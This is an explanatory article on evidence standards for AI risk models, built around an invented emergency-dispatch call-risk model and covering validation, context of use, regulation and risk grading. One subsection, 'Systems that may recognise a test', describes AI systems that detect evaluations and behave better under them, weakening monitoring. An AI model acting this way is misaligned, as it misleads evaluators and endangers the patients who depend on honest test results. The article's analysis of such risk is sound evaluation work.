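# Evidence standards for analytic AI systems, from research to emergency use

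## What an evidence standard is and why one system may need several

An analytic AI system is one that produces a classification, estimate, forecast or recommendation that informs or triggers a decision. Examples include programs that estimate a patient's risk of dying or forecast next month's demand for hospital beds. An evidence standard is the kind, amount and quality of evidence that somebody requires before people may use such a system in a given way. Regulators, buyers, hospitals and research funders all set such standards. A well-known example is the *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments and technologies to adopt. The framework sorts products into tiers and attaches a set of standards to each tier. NICE's *Evidence standards tables* contain 21 standards, and three of the nine on design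 do not apply to products in tier A.

Assurance means checking whether a system meets such a standard and reporting the result. The term comes from accountancy. For AI, the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is.

Evidence always concerns a particular use. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, asks drug makers to state first the question a model will help answer, and then its "context of use", the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. A slightly wider definition, which also suits other fields, covers the question a system helps answer, the role its output plays, and the people, place and conditions involved.

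A standard also needs a comparator to measure the system against, usually current practice without it. The choice of comparator can change the conclusion. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied Swedish dispatchers who had one free ambulance and several patients waiting. Dispatchers using a risk model sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases, counting ties as correct. Dispatchers without the model did so in 62.5%, so the gain over current practice was 5.8 percentage points. Compared with chance, which would have achieved 55.7%, the gain would have been 12.6 points.

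### The call-risk model and its six uses

Take an invented system, the call-risk model. It processes the words of an emergency call and estimates the caller's chance of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours (the patient's chance, where somebody else makes the call). Real systems come close to it. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, built models from Swedish dispatch and ambulance records to predict hospital admission, critical care and death within two days. The call-risk model has six possible uses:

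1. Researchers run it over old call records for a retrospective study, for example of whether severe emergencies rise during heatwaves.
2. One dispatch centre tries it out in a pilot.
3. A hospital takes advice from it on how many staff to put on each shift.
4. A ministry takes advice from it on where to put ambulance stations.
5. A dispatch centre lets it send ambulances without human approval.
6. Dispatchers use it during a surge, when calls outnumber ambulances, to rank the people waiting.

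The software is the same in all six. To see why the evidence cannot be, it helps to have some numbers.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Suppose a dispatch centre takes 10,000 calls and 200 of them are critical, meaning the caller dies or needs intensive care within 24 hours. The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 2%. The model flags a call when its estimate passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of critical calls it flags, and specificity is the share of non-critical calls it leaves unflagged. Suppose both are 90%.

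| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches 180 critical calls, misses 20 and raises 980 false alarms, so only 15.5% of its flags are right. Statisticians call that last figure the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate as well as on the model:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

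If the call-risk model stays the same but the base rate falls to 0.7%, the share of correct flags drops to 6%. At a base rate of 24%, it rises to 74%. Base rates this far apart do occur in emergency medicine. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a model on 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen, of which 0.7% concerned a cardiac arrest. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, much higher than the call-risk model's, but only 17.8% of its flags were correct. In *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked only at suspected heart and lung emergencies in the Chinese city of Nanning, where 24.2% of cases in 2025 had a critical outcome. The figure was 35.3% over the previous four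 years, so a base rate can also shift within one city.

Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. The call-risk model is 90% accurate, but a rule that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

Which numbers matter depends on the use. A hospital that planned its shifts by counting flags would prepare for 1,160 critical patients and receive some of the 200 actual ones. Adding up the estimated risks would work better, but this requires good calibration, meaning that the estimates match the proportion of people who then fall critically ill. Calibrated estimates add up to roughly the right total even if they cannot identify which callers will become critical. Ranking people in a surge depends instead on discrimination, the model's ability to give higher estimates to those who do become critical. The ranking would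 stay the same even if every estimate were twice as high as it should be. With automatic dispatch, each of the 980 false alarms may send out an ambulance, and no dispatcher rechecks the 20 misses. The ministry needs to know where the misses occur, because if they cluster in a few rural districts, its map of need will be wrong even if the national average is good.

Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) report a similar contrast in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, which draws on 41 papers about evaluating AI in health care. A triage system needs high discrimination, whereas a system that predicts risk for a decision that doctor and patient make together must be accurate and precise for all types of patients. Morley and colleagues advise developers to agree with clinicians beforehand on what counts as correct.

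### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Six kinds of evidence can support a claim about how a system works in real use. The order below is close to the one that Health Education England, then the English health service's training body, set out for medical AI.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out data | Does the model work on cases from the same source that its developers kept out of training? | Whether it works in another place or a later year |
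| External validation | Does the finished model work on data from places or times that played no part in building it? | Whether it copes with live data, or works at the next site |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide? | How those people would react to the output |
| Prospective study with visible output | What happens when staff use it in their daily work? | Whether the system caused any change |
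| Randomised trial | Do decisions or outcomes improve compared with a group without the system? | Whether the effect holds elsewhere, for other patients or years later |
| Monitoring in use | Does it still work, here and now? | What would have happened without it |

A model can score well on held-out data for the wrong reasons. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to find hip fractures in X-rays. Its c-statistic on held-out images was 0.78. The c-statistic, also called the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it; 0.5 is no better than chance. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips from similar patients, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital factors, such as the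 scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Most of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the circumstances of the scan.

External validation catches some of this. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of that drop arose because the new patients were more alike and so harder to tell apart, which is not a fault of the models. Many developers skip external validation, or at least do not mention it. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, ran a keyword search on the abstracts of 4,354 papers from 2025 on clinical prediction models and found that 13.9% described an external validation. The search probably missed some that only the full text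 describes. They also stress the "validation gap", the difference between the setting of a validation study and the setting where the model is meant to be used. A good result in a large city hospital may be very weak evidence that a model will work in a rural dispatch centre. This is one reason to be wary of the word "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that readers can wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use.

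Live data canLead to new problems. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when its developers ran it silently on new patients. They traced the failure to shifts in the infants' ages and in which kidney was blocked, and to a change in image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. But because clinicians never see the output, this kind of test doesn't measure the system's effect on them. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, a protocol for a study of heart failure patients, says the study cannot estimate how the model's performance would change once physicians saw the predictions and acted on them.

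A prospective study with visible output includes those people, along with the practical problems of daily work. In Copenhagen, for instance, downtime kept a quarter of all calls from reaching the model. Without a control group, however, such a study cannot separate the system's effect from other changes in the same months, such as a mild winter or extra ambulances.

Randomisation solves that problem, and the Copenhagen trial shows why it is worth doing. The model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues showed dispatchers the alerts in a random half of the calls that the model flagged and suppressed them in the rest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Both figures exceed 77.5% because the comparison included only calls that the model had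 flagged.) The model was accurate, but dispatchers often did not act on its alerts. A test on held-out data, an external validation or a silent trial could not have revealed this, because dispatchers do not see the alerts in any of them.

Randomised trials have limits too. The Swedish trial found a benefit, but Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can determine whether the result is statistically significant. They included only low-priority patients in two regions, and judged who was sickest by vital signs rather than survival. The ministry also could not use a trial like this to check whether a map of ambulance stations is right.

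Monitoring comes last because it continues for as long as the system runs. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial, and it supplements the earlier evidence without replacing it. Monitoring can reveal that a model's estimates have drifted away from actual outcomes, as happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, the model's average estimate was 5.6%, against an actual death rate of 4.1%. By 2011, as Van Calster and colleagues recount, the estimate had risen to 7.6% while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. The c-statistic, which measures how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive, showed no steady decline in those years, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the growing error. Monitoring can also make an effective system look inaccurate. If a flagged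 caller gets an ambulance sooner and therefore recovers at home, the flag will look like a false alarm.

### Two meanings of "emergency use"

People use the phrase "emergency use" for two different situations. In the first, a service handles emergencies every day and the AI system is part of that planned work. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of this kind for the EU's AI Act. It treats a system that assigns a level of urgency to calls to 112, the European emergency number, as high-risk, but places one that estimates healing times to help a hospital manage its beds outside the emergency category. The service may have only seconds to handle each call, but it has months or years to test the system before relying on it.

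The second situation is the exceptional use of an unproven system during a crisis, when waiting for evidence may itself lead to deaths. COVID-19 illustrated the danger. Van Calster and colleagues report tests of one model of the risk of dying in hospital on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. In a new setting, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could be expected to fall anywhere between 0.23 and 1.89. A hospital that adopted the model unchecked might therefore have worked with estimates about four times the true risk, or about half of it. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19*, which tested such models on US veterans, concludes that nobody should adopt the models' predictions for a different mix of patients without appropriate validation.

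Ranking callers during a surge can be either routine use or crisis use. Ambulance shortages in the two Swedish regions were frequent enough for a trial to analyse 1,245 of them. If a service has tested a tool for such shortages, using it is routine even on an unusually busy night. A dispatch centre would be making crisis use of the call-risk model if it switched the model on in the second week of an epidemic, for a disease absent from the training data. Nobody could know the base rate or the model's sensitivity beforehand.

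## Define the use and check which existing evidence still applies

A dispatch centre that has run the call-risk model on ordinary days for a year will have many test results. If it now wants to use the model to rank callers during a surge, its managers need to know which results still apply. They can work this out only after describing both uses in the same format.

### Writing a context-of-use statement

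In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for a detailed description of what the model estimates, how people will use the output, and whether they will also consult other information. One of its two hypothetical examples concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant was observed for 24 hours after a dose. The drug maker now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home, and it states that the model's output will be the only basis for that decision. In the other example, a model checks camera images of every vial for the right fill volume, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. Because of those measurements, staff rely less on the model, and the FDA expects less evidence than if the model were the only check.

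Outside drug regulation it helps to add the users, the population, the time available and what happens on error. (The FDA deals with the cost of errors separately, when it rates the risk.) For two of the call-risk model's uses, the statements might look like this:

| Field | Staffing advice for a hospital | Ranking callers in a surge |
|---|---|---|
| What the model estimates | Each patient's chance of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours | The same |
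| Question | How many critically ill patients should each shift expect next week? | Which waiting patient should get the next free ambulance? |
| Role of the output | Planners add up recent estimates by hour and weekday | The estimates put patients in order, and a dispatcher chooses |
| Other evidence | Last year's admissions, ward managers' judgement | The dispatcher's notes and, if there is time, a call back |
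| Users | Two planners with training in statistics | Any dispatcher on duty, including new staff |
| Population | Everyone who calls from the hospital's area | Adults still waiting after dispatchers have sent ambulances to the most urgent cases |
| Time available | Several days | Under a minute |
| What happens on error | A shift is short of nurses and a manager calls in more | A critically ill patient sits at the bottom of the list and may die there |

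Only the top row is the same, and that is the row a product brochure would describe.

The population row is easy to overlook. Suppose dispatchers send ambulances at once to 2,000 of the 10,000 callers, including 150 of the 200 critical ones. That leaves 50 critical patients among the remaining 8,000 callers, a base rate of about 0.6%. Even if sensitivity and specificity both stayed at 90%, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 15.5% to about 5%. They probably would not stay at 90%, because the remaining 50 are the patients whose calls did not alarm a trained dispatcher.

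A statement should also be specific enough that people can notice when a use falls outside it. "Supports emergency care" is too broad to rule out any emergency use. Because the table limits the use to adults, a dispatcher can see that the ranking does not apply when a parent calls about a baby.

### When a new use shifts legal duties

The people who use a system write its context of use. The provider, the organisation that supplies the system under its own name, sets its intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

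Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot escape the Act's high-risk rules by keeping those documents vague. If a provider presents a general-purpose system, or another system with many possible uses, as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes it. Suppose a company sells the call-risk model as "risk estimates for any health service". Its terms forbid emergency use, but its website shows a dispatcher ranking calls. Under the draft, ranking emergency calls would be part of the intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the Act should be interpreted.

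The user can end up with the provider's duties too. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, this happens to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

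The last case could easily apply to a dispatch centre. Suppose a supplier sells the call-risk model only for planning hospital shifts, a use outside the high-risk categories, and the centre starts ranking emergency calls with it. The centre becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original supplier must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the centre would have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the old evidence. The centre should check whether the supplier has set this restriction before it signs the contract. The rules for this group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*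 (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance or alter the purpose that the assessment covered. It is often unclear which changes qualify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might extend it to every job it advertises, retrain it each year on new applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Any of these could change the tool's risks. Schnurr also warns against defining a changed purpose too broadly, because a company whose personnel staff summarise CVs with a general chatbot might then become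 the provider of a high-risk system. The warning deserves some weight, though the paper comes from a project that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others.

Canada has a simpler approach for federal departments that automate decisions about people and businesses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists kinds of change that bring an older system under the directive, and kinds that do not. For systems from after April 2020, a significant modification calls for a new Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire with which departments rate a system's effects. The two regimes treat common changes as follows:

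| Change | EU, high-risk system | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it; less clear if the use stays within one legal category | New assessment, even for a related service |
| New population | Unclear if the purpose stays the same | New assessment |
| Retraining | Not substantial if the provider planned and documented the change beforehand | No new assessment unless it significantly affects how the system works |
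| New decision threshold | Unclear | On neither list |
| Better underlying model | Depends on whether the original assessment foresaw it and on its effect | New assessment if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities |
| Security patch | Usually maintenance, if it does not affect compliance | No new assessment |

Canada's list is easier to apply and stricter about new populations. The gap on thresholds matters because changing a threshold can double the number of missed patients without any change to the code.

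Evidence can also go out of date even when nobody has changed the system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it, following a plan that the original assessment covered, so the change probably does not count as substantial. The ward system may still perform worse, because it now receives ratings unlike those it was tested on. Checking whether a change has legal consequences is therefore not enough to establish that existing evidence still applies.

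### Why good results may not carry over: the Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

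The results were far worse than Epic's own. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. These figures imply that only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The results differed partly because the two evaluations defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not very meaningful clinically. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had measured something different.

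The poor result at Michigan was part of a wide spread across external validations of this first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so a hospital could have found a published study to support almost any view of the model.

Those numbers apply to the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model that each hospital trains on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. More than 100 organisations still used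 the old version in August 2025, and the new version's results are not evidence that the old one works.

The four sites also show why a result from one hospital may not hold in the next, even with the same product.

**Patients.** With thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 1.8% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. Michigan's rate was 4.1%. Combining MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity with Michigan's base rate would predict that 39% of alerts at Michigan were correct. The actual figure was 13%, because specificity there was only 83%, so correcting for the base rate alone would have made the forecast worse. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common at specialist centres like Michigan.

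**Data entry.** The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals get one faster than others. The study therefore had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at one site and 30.1% at another. The call-risk model would have a similar problem if one centre gave it full transcripts and another gave it dispatchers' abbreviated notes.

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would miss more patients if it copied Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would get more alerts if the threshold there were lowered to 14.

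**Question.** The 60% counts alerts raised at any time before sepsis began. For predicting sepsis within the next four hours, the same model with the same thresholds had a sensitivity of 25% to 44%. A hospital that wants to send a nurse to the bedside as soon as an alert is raised needs these lower figures.

**Users.** Clinicians saw the alerts during the study, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether they ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore have prompted orders that made the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Results from testing the model alone can still apply when the users change, but results from testing people's decisions may not apply to new staff. Where a person remains involved, the FDA recommends evaluating the person and the model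 together.

Every site in the study had tuned the model to its own patients, so the results do not show how it performs without tuning. The results also may not apply after a later update. Under the FDA's draft, the response depends on the size of the change and its effect on performance, and a large change may require retraining and retesting.

### What two settings must share

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when a result from one setting can be used in another, which they call transportability. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, then marks each point where the two settings may differ. Sometimes the analyst can calculate the answer for the new setting by combining old results with some measurements taken there, but in other cases only a new study can help.

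The simplest case is a difference in the mix of patients. Suppose that in one city the call-risk model catches 95% of critical calls with an obvious sign, such as collapse, and 70% of those with vague complaints. Obvious cases make up 80% of the city's critical calls, so overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. In a rural district where the split is half and half, sensitivity should be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, and the model would miss 35 of 200 critical calls instead of 20. The district can estimate this by counting its own cases of each type, without repeating the whole test.

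The same reasoning works for the effect of an action, such as showing dispatchers an alert:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), added up over all groups z

Here y is the outcome, such as an ambulance arriving in time, and do(x) means that somebody actually shows the alert. The asterisk marks the new setting. The first term on the right comes from the old trial and gives the chance of the outcome within each group of patients. The second is each group's share of patients in the new setting.

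For the old results to apply, the model must perform the same *within* each group in both settings. The mix of groups may differ as long as somebody measures it. If rural dispatchers type shorter notes, the model may catch fewer than 70% of the vague cases, and the sum above will be wrong even if the district counts its patients accurately. The calculation for Michigan went wrong in the same way, because it assumed that specificity would stay the same. Results from the old setting cannot reveal such a difference, so somebody has to know how the two places work or test the model on a sample of local calls.

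### Systems that may recognise a test

For some recent AI systems, a test may be a different setting from actual use, because a system that can reason about its situation may work out that it is being tested. Outsiders may also find it harder to notice when such a system misbehaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of AI systems before their release, warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that the systems will always behave as intended.

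If a model behaves better when it identifies a situation as a possible test, its test results will be too favourable. Good results alone cannot rule this out. The kind of reweighting described for the rural district cannot correct the problem if nearly all the test cases come from situations that the model identified as possible tests.

How much this matters for an analytic system depends on how the system works. A simple version of the call-risk model turns words into a number and cannot reason about its situation. The concern becomes real if the supplier rebuilds the model on a general-purpose language model, especially one that can look up records or send ambulances by itself. Accuracy on call transcripts is probably less at risk than conduct, such as whether the system obeys a rule never to cancel an ambulance. A silent trial helps with both because live calls arrive through the normal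 channel and contain few signs of a test, whereas replayed calls with old dates or blanked-out names are easier to recognise as tests.

### Sorting the old evidence

A dispatch centre can now go through its pile of results in this order:

1. For each result, write down the context of use in which it arose. Add the model version, the threshold, the definition of the outcome and the way staff entered the data.
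2. Compare this with the statement for the new use, field by field, and mark every difference.
3. If none of the differences could affect the result, reuse it. EU product rules follow the same principle: as Schnurr notes, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves untouched.
4. If a difference could affect the result but the centre can measure how much, reuse it after a check. This may be a recalculation from saved records or a small local test. Decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable.
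5. If the result answers a different question, or nobody can measure the effect of the difference, set it aside.

Suppose the centre has evidence from the hospital's staffing project and from its own pilot on ordinary days, and now wants to rank callers during a surge.

| Old evidence | Verdict | Reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns an estimate within two seconds at peak call volume | Reusable | Holds if the version, the computers and the peak volume are the same |
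| The c-statistic for all callers | Reusable after a check | Recalculate it for callers who had to wait |
| The share of critical calls below the old threshold | Reusable after a check | Recalculate it for waiting callers, with the cut-off for the lowest priority group |
| Estimated risks added up to the right number of critical patients | Not reusable | A correct total does not show that the order is right |
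| Dispatchers made better decisions with the model in the pilot | Not reusable | In a surge they have less time and a different choice to make |
| Accuracy of an earlier version of the model | Not reusable | Run the new version on the same calls, if its developers did not train on them |

The centre will not be able to tell whether some results still apply, for instance because the supplier will not disclose which patients it tested the model on. The centre should not reuse these results.

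## Rate the risk from the output's influence and the cost of error

After sorting its old results, a dispatch centre has to decide how much new evidence to gather. Regulators of drugs and medical devices base this decision on two ratings. Model influence is how much a decision rests on the system's output compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. Together they give a risk grade, usually low, medium or high, and a higher grade calls for stronger evidence.

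### From metal implants to AI

The method comes from *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Engineers use it for computer models that apply the laws of physics, such as one that estimates whether a metal implant will crack under repeated load. The model has less influence if they also test real implants in a laboratory than if the model is their only evidence.

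The grade then guides how thoroughly engineers must check whether the software solves its equations correctly, whether its results match real measurements, and how closely those measurements resemble the intended use (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, *In silico trials*, 2021).

The FDA issued guidance on applying the standard to devices in November 2023. In the agency's webinar on that guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), an FDA scientist explained that the guidance does not cover pure machine learning. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 extended the method to AI models that supply evidence about drugs. According to the FDA's notice of the draft, the agency also drew on more than 800 comments on two earlier discussion papers and on its experience with over 300 submissions involving AI.

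An engineer can check the equations of a physical model without any patient data. The call-risk model learned its patterns from old calls and has no such equations, so nearly all the evidence for it must come from test data.

The draft is not yet final. It is missing from the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the year's guidance and has a latest entry dated 20 October 2026. A similar guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), is final and applies the same two ratings to many kinds of computer model, including machine learning. Drug regulators agreed on it in January 2026 through the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets their common rules. The FDA issued it in June, and it took effect in the EU in July.

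### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft asks drug makers to do the following:

1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence.
3. Rate influence and consequence, and combine them into a grade for "model risk".
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is good enough for this use. The plan describes the model, its training and its tests. The test data should be independent of the data used in development, and every performance figure should have a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance might have shifted it.
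5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

If the evidence falls short at step 7, the drug maker can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it must revise or give up this use of the model.

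The FDA works through its two examples only as far as step 3. The model that decides which trial participants go home after a dose has a high model risk. Its influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence of an error is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment.

For the model that checks vials, consequence is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors, for instance if a nurse cannot draw up the full dose. But staff also measure samples from each batch, which reduces the model's influence to low and model risk to medium. The sampling does not change the consequence rating, because the FDA wants drug makers to rate consequence regardless of how they use the model.

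The low rating for influence is open to question because the model has a great deal of influence over whether rare faults are detected, though little over whether common ones are. Suppose staff measure 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If 10% of the vials are underfilled, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. If only 1% are underfilled, the sample has a 60% chance of including none, in which case only the model can catch the fault.

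The same vial check might get a higher grade under M15. When the two ratings differ, the European Medicines Agency allows the more influential one to determine the grade if the drug maker explains why.

### Grading by medical purpose or function

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, published a similar grid in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grid combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the information for the patient's care. Its highest category is IV.

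| Patient's situation | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives care | Information informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Triage counts as driving care, so a tool that ranks callers with possible heart attacks would fall into category III. The columns resemble model influence, but they depend on the purpose of the information, not on what other evidence is available. The tool would stay in category III even if dispatchers had two other sources to consult.

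In 2025 the forum added *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, which explains how to describe a product in detail and use that description to work out how the product could cause harm. It does not introduce new numbered categories.

NICE, the English advisory body, grades digital health products by function. Tier A products help to run the health service and have no direct effect on a patient's health. Tier B products help people to live healthily, keep health diaries or communicate about their care. Tier C products inform or drive care, or diagnose or treat a condition. The call-risk model would be in tier A if it were used for staffing and in tier C if it were used to rank callers. The tiers are easy for buyers to apply because a product's description usually makes its function clear. But tier C would include both automatic dispatch and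 a pilot in which dispatchers made every decision themselves.

### What evidence a grade demands

None of these frameworks translates a grade into a fixed amount of evidence. The FDA may ask for only minimal information about certain low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything listed under step 4 and more. It also expects these models to meet stricter acceptance criteria, the results required for approval. Its draft doesn't separately describe what a medium grade requires. Under M15, every model must at least meet the accepted standards for its type, and external validation is essential in some cases. NICE expects tier C products to have studies that show their claimed benefits, but sets no minimum accuracy.

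V&V 40 comes closest to specifying how much evidence is enough. It sets out levels of rigour for each aspect of a test. For the number of samples, the levels are one, several, and a statistically relevant number, and a medium risk grade might justify the middle level. But the FDA scientist told device makers that the level they need depends on the case and that they should probably discuss it with the agency. These levels also suit implants better than AI. A single implant that cracks under the worst expected load can reveal a design flaw, but a single output reveals almost nothing about a model that is right 90% of the time.

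The FDA left the amounts open on purpose. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft and now advises drug companies, told Trang (2026) in *A former AI regulator, now in industry* that the agency wanted to avoid dictating exact steps. She has since seen companies interpret the guidance as conservatively as possible because they fear inspections, and wants the FDA to publish more worked cases. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the Critical Path Institute had already asked for a clearer explanation of the risk matrix, and that the drug lobby group PhRMA wanted the recommendations to reflect how autonomously different models work.

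### The six uses of the call-risk model

The FDA's examples give grades for only two combinations of ratings, so a dispatch centre needs a rule for the others. In the table below, the grade is the higher rating if the two are one level apart, and medium if one is low and the other high.

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study of heatwaves | High: the model supplies the main measurement | Low: no caller's care changes, and other researchers can correct the finding | Medium |
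| Pilot at one dispatch centre | Low: dispatchers set the priority first, and the estimate can only raise it | High: a critically ill caller may wait too long | Medium |
| Staffing advice for a hospital | Medium: planners also use last year's admissions and managers' judgement | Medium: a shift may be short of nurses, but a manager can call in more | Medium |
| Advice to a ministry on ambulance stations | Medium: travel times and costs also count | High: a badly placed station delays help to a whole district | High |
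| Automatic dispatch | High: nobody approves the decision | High: a critically ill caller may wait too long | High |
| Ranking callers in a surge | High: a dispatcher chooses, but has under a minute | High: a patient at the bottom of the list may die | High |

Some of these ratings depend on how the output is used. If dispatchers in the pilot saw the estimate before setting a priority and could use it to lower one, influence would rise to at least medium and the grade to high. The heatwave study would also need a higher consequence rating if a city planned to rewrite its emergency plans based on the results.

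Three uses have a medium grade but need different evidence. The researchers must show that the model makes the same kinds of error on hot days as on cool ones, because otherwise a change in how callers describe their symptoms could look like a rise in severe emergencies. The hospital needs estimates that add up to the right number of patients. The pilot needs a way to find critically ill callers whom both the dispatcher and the model missed. The grade helps set how strong the evidence must be, but only the context of use can determine what kind is relevant.

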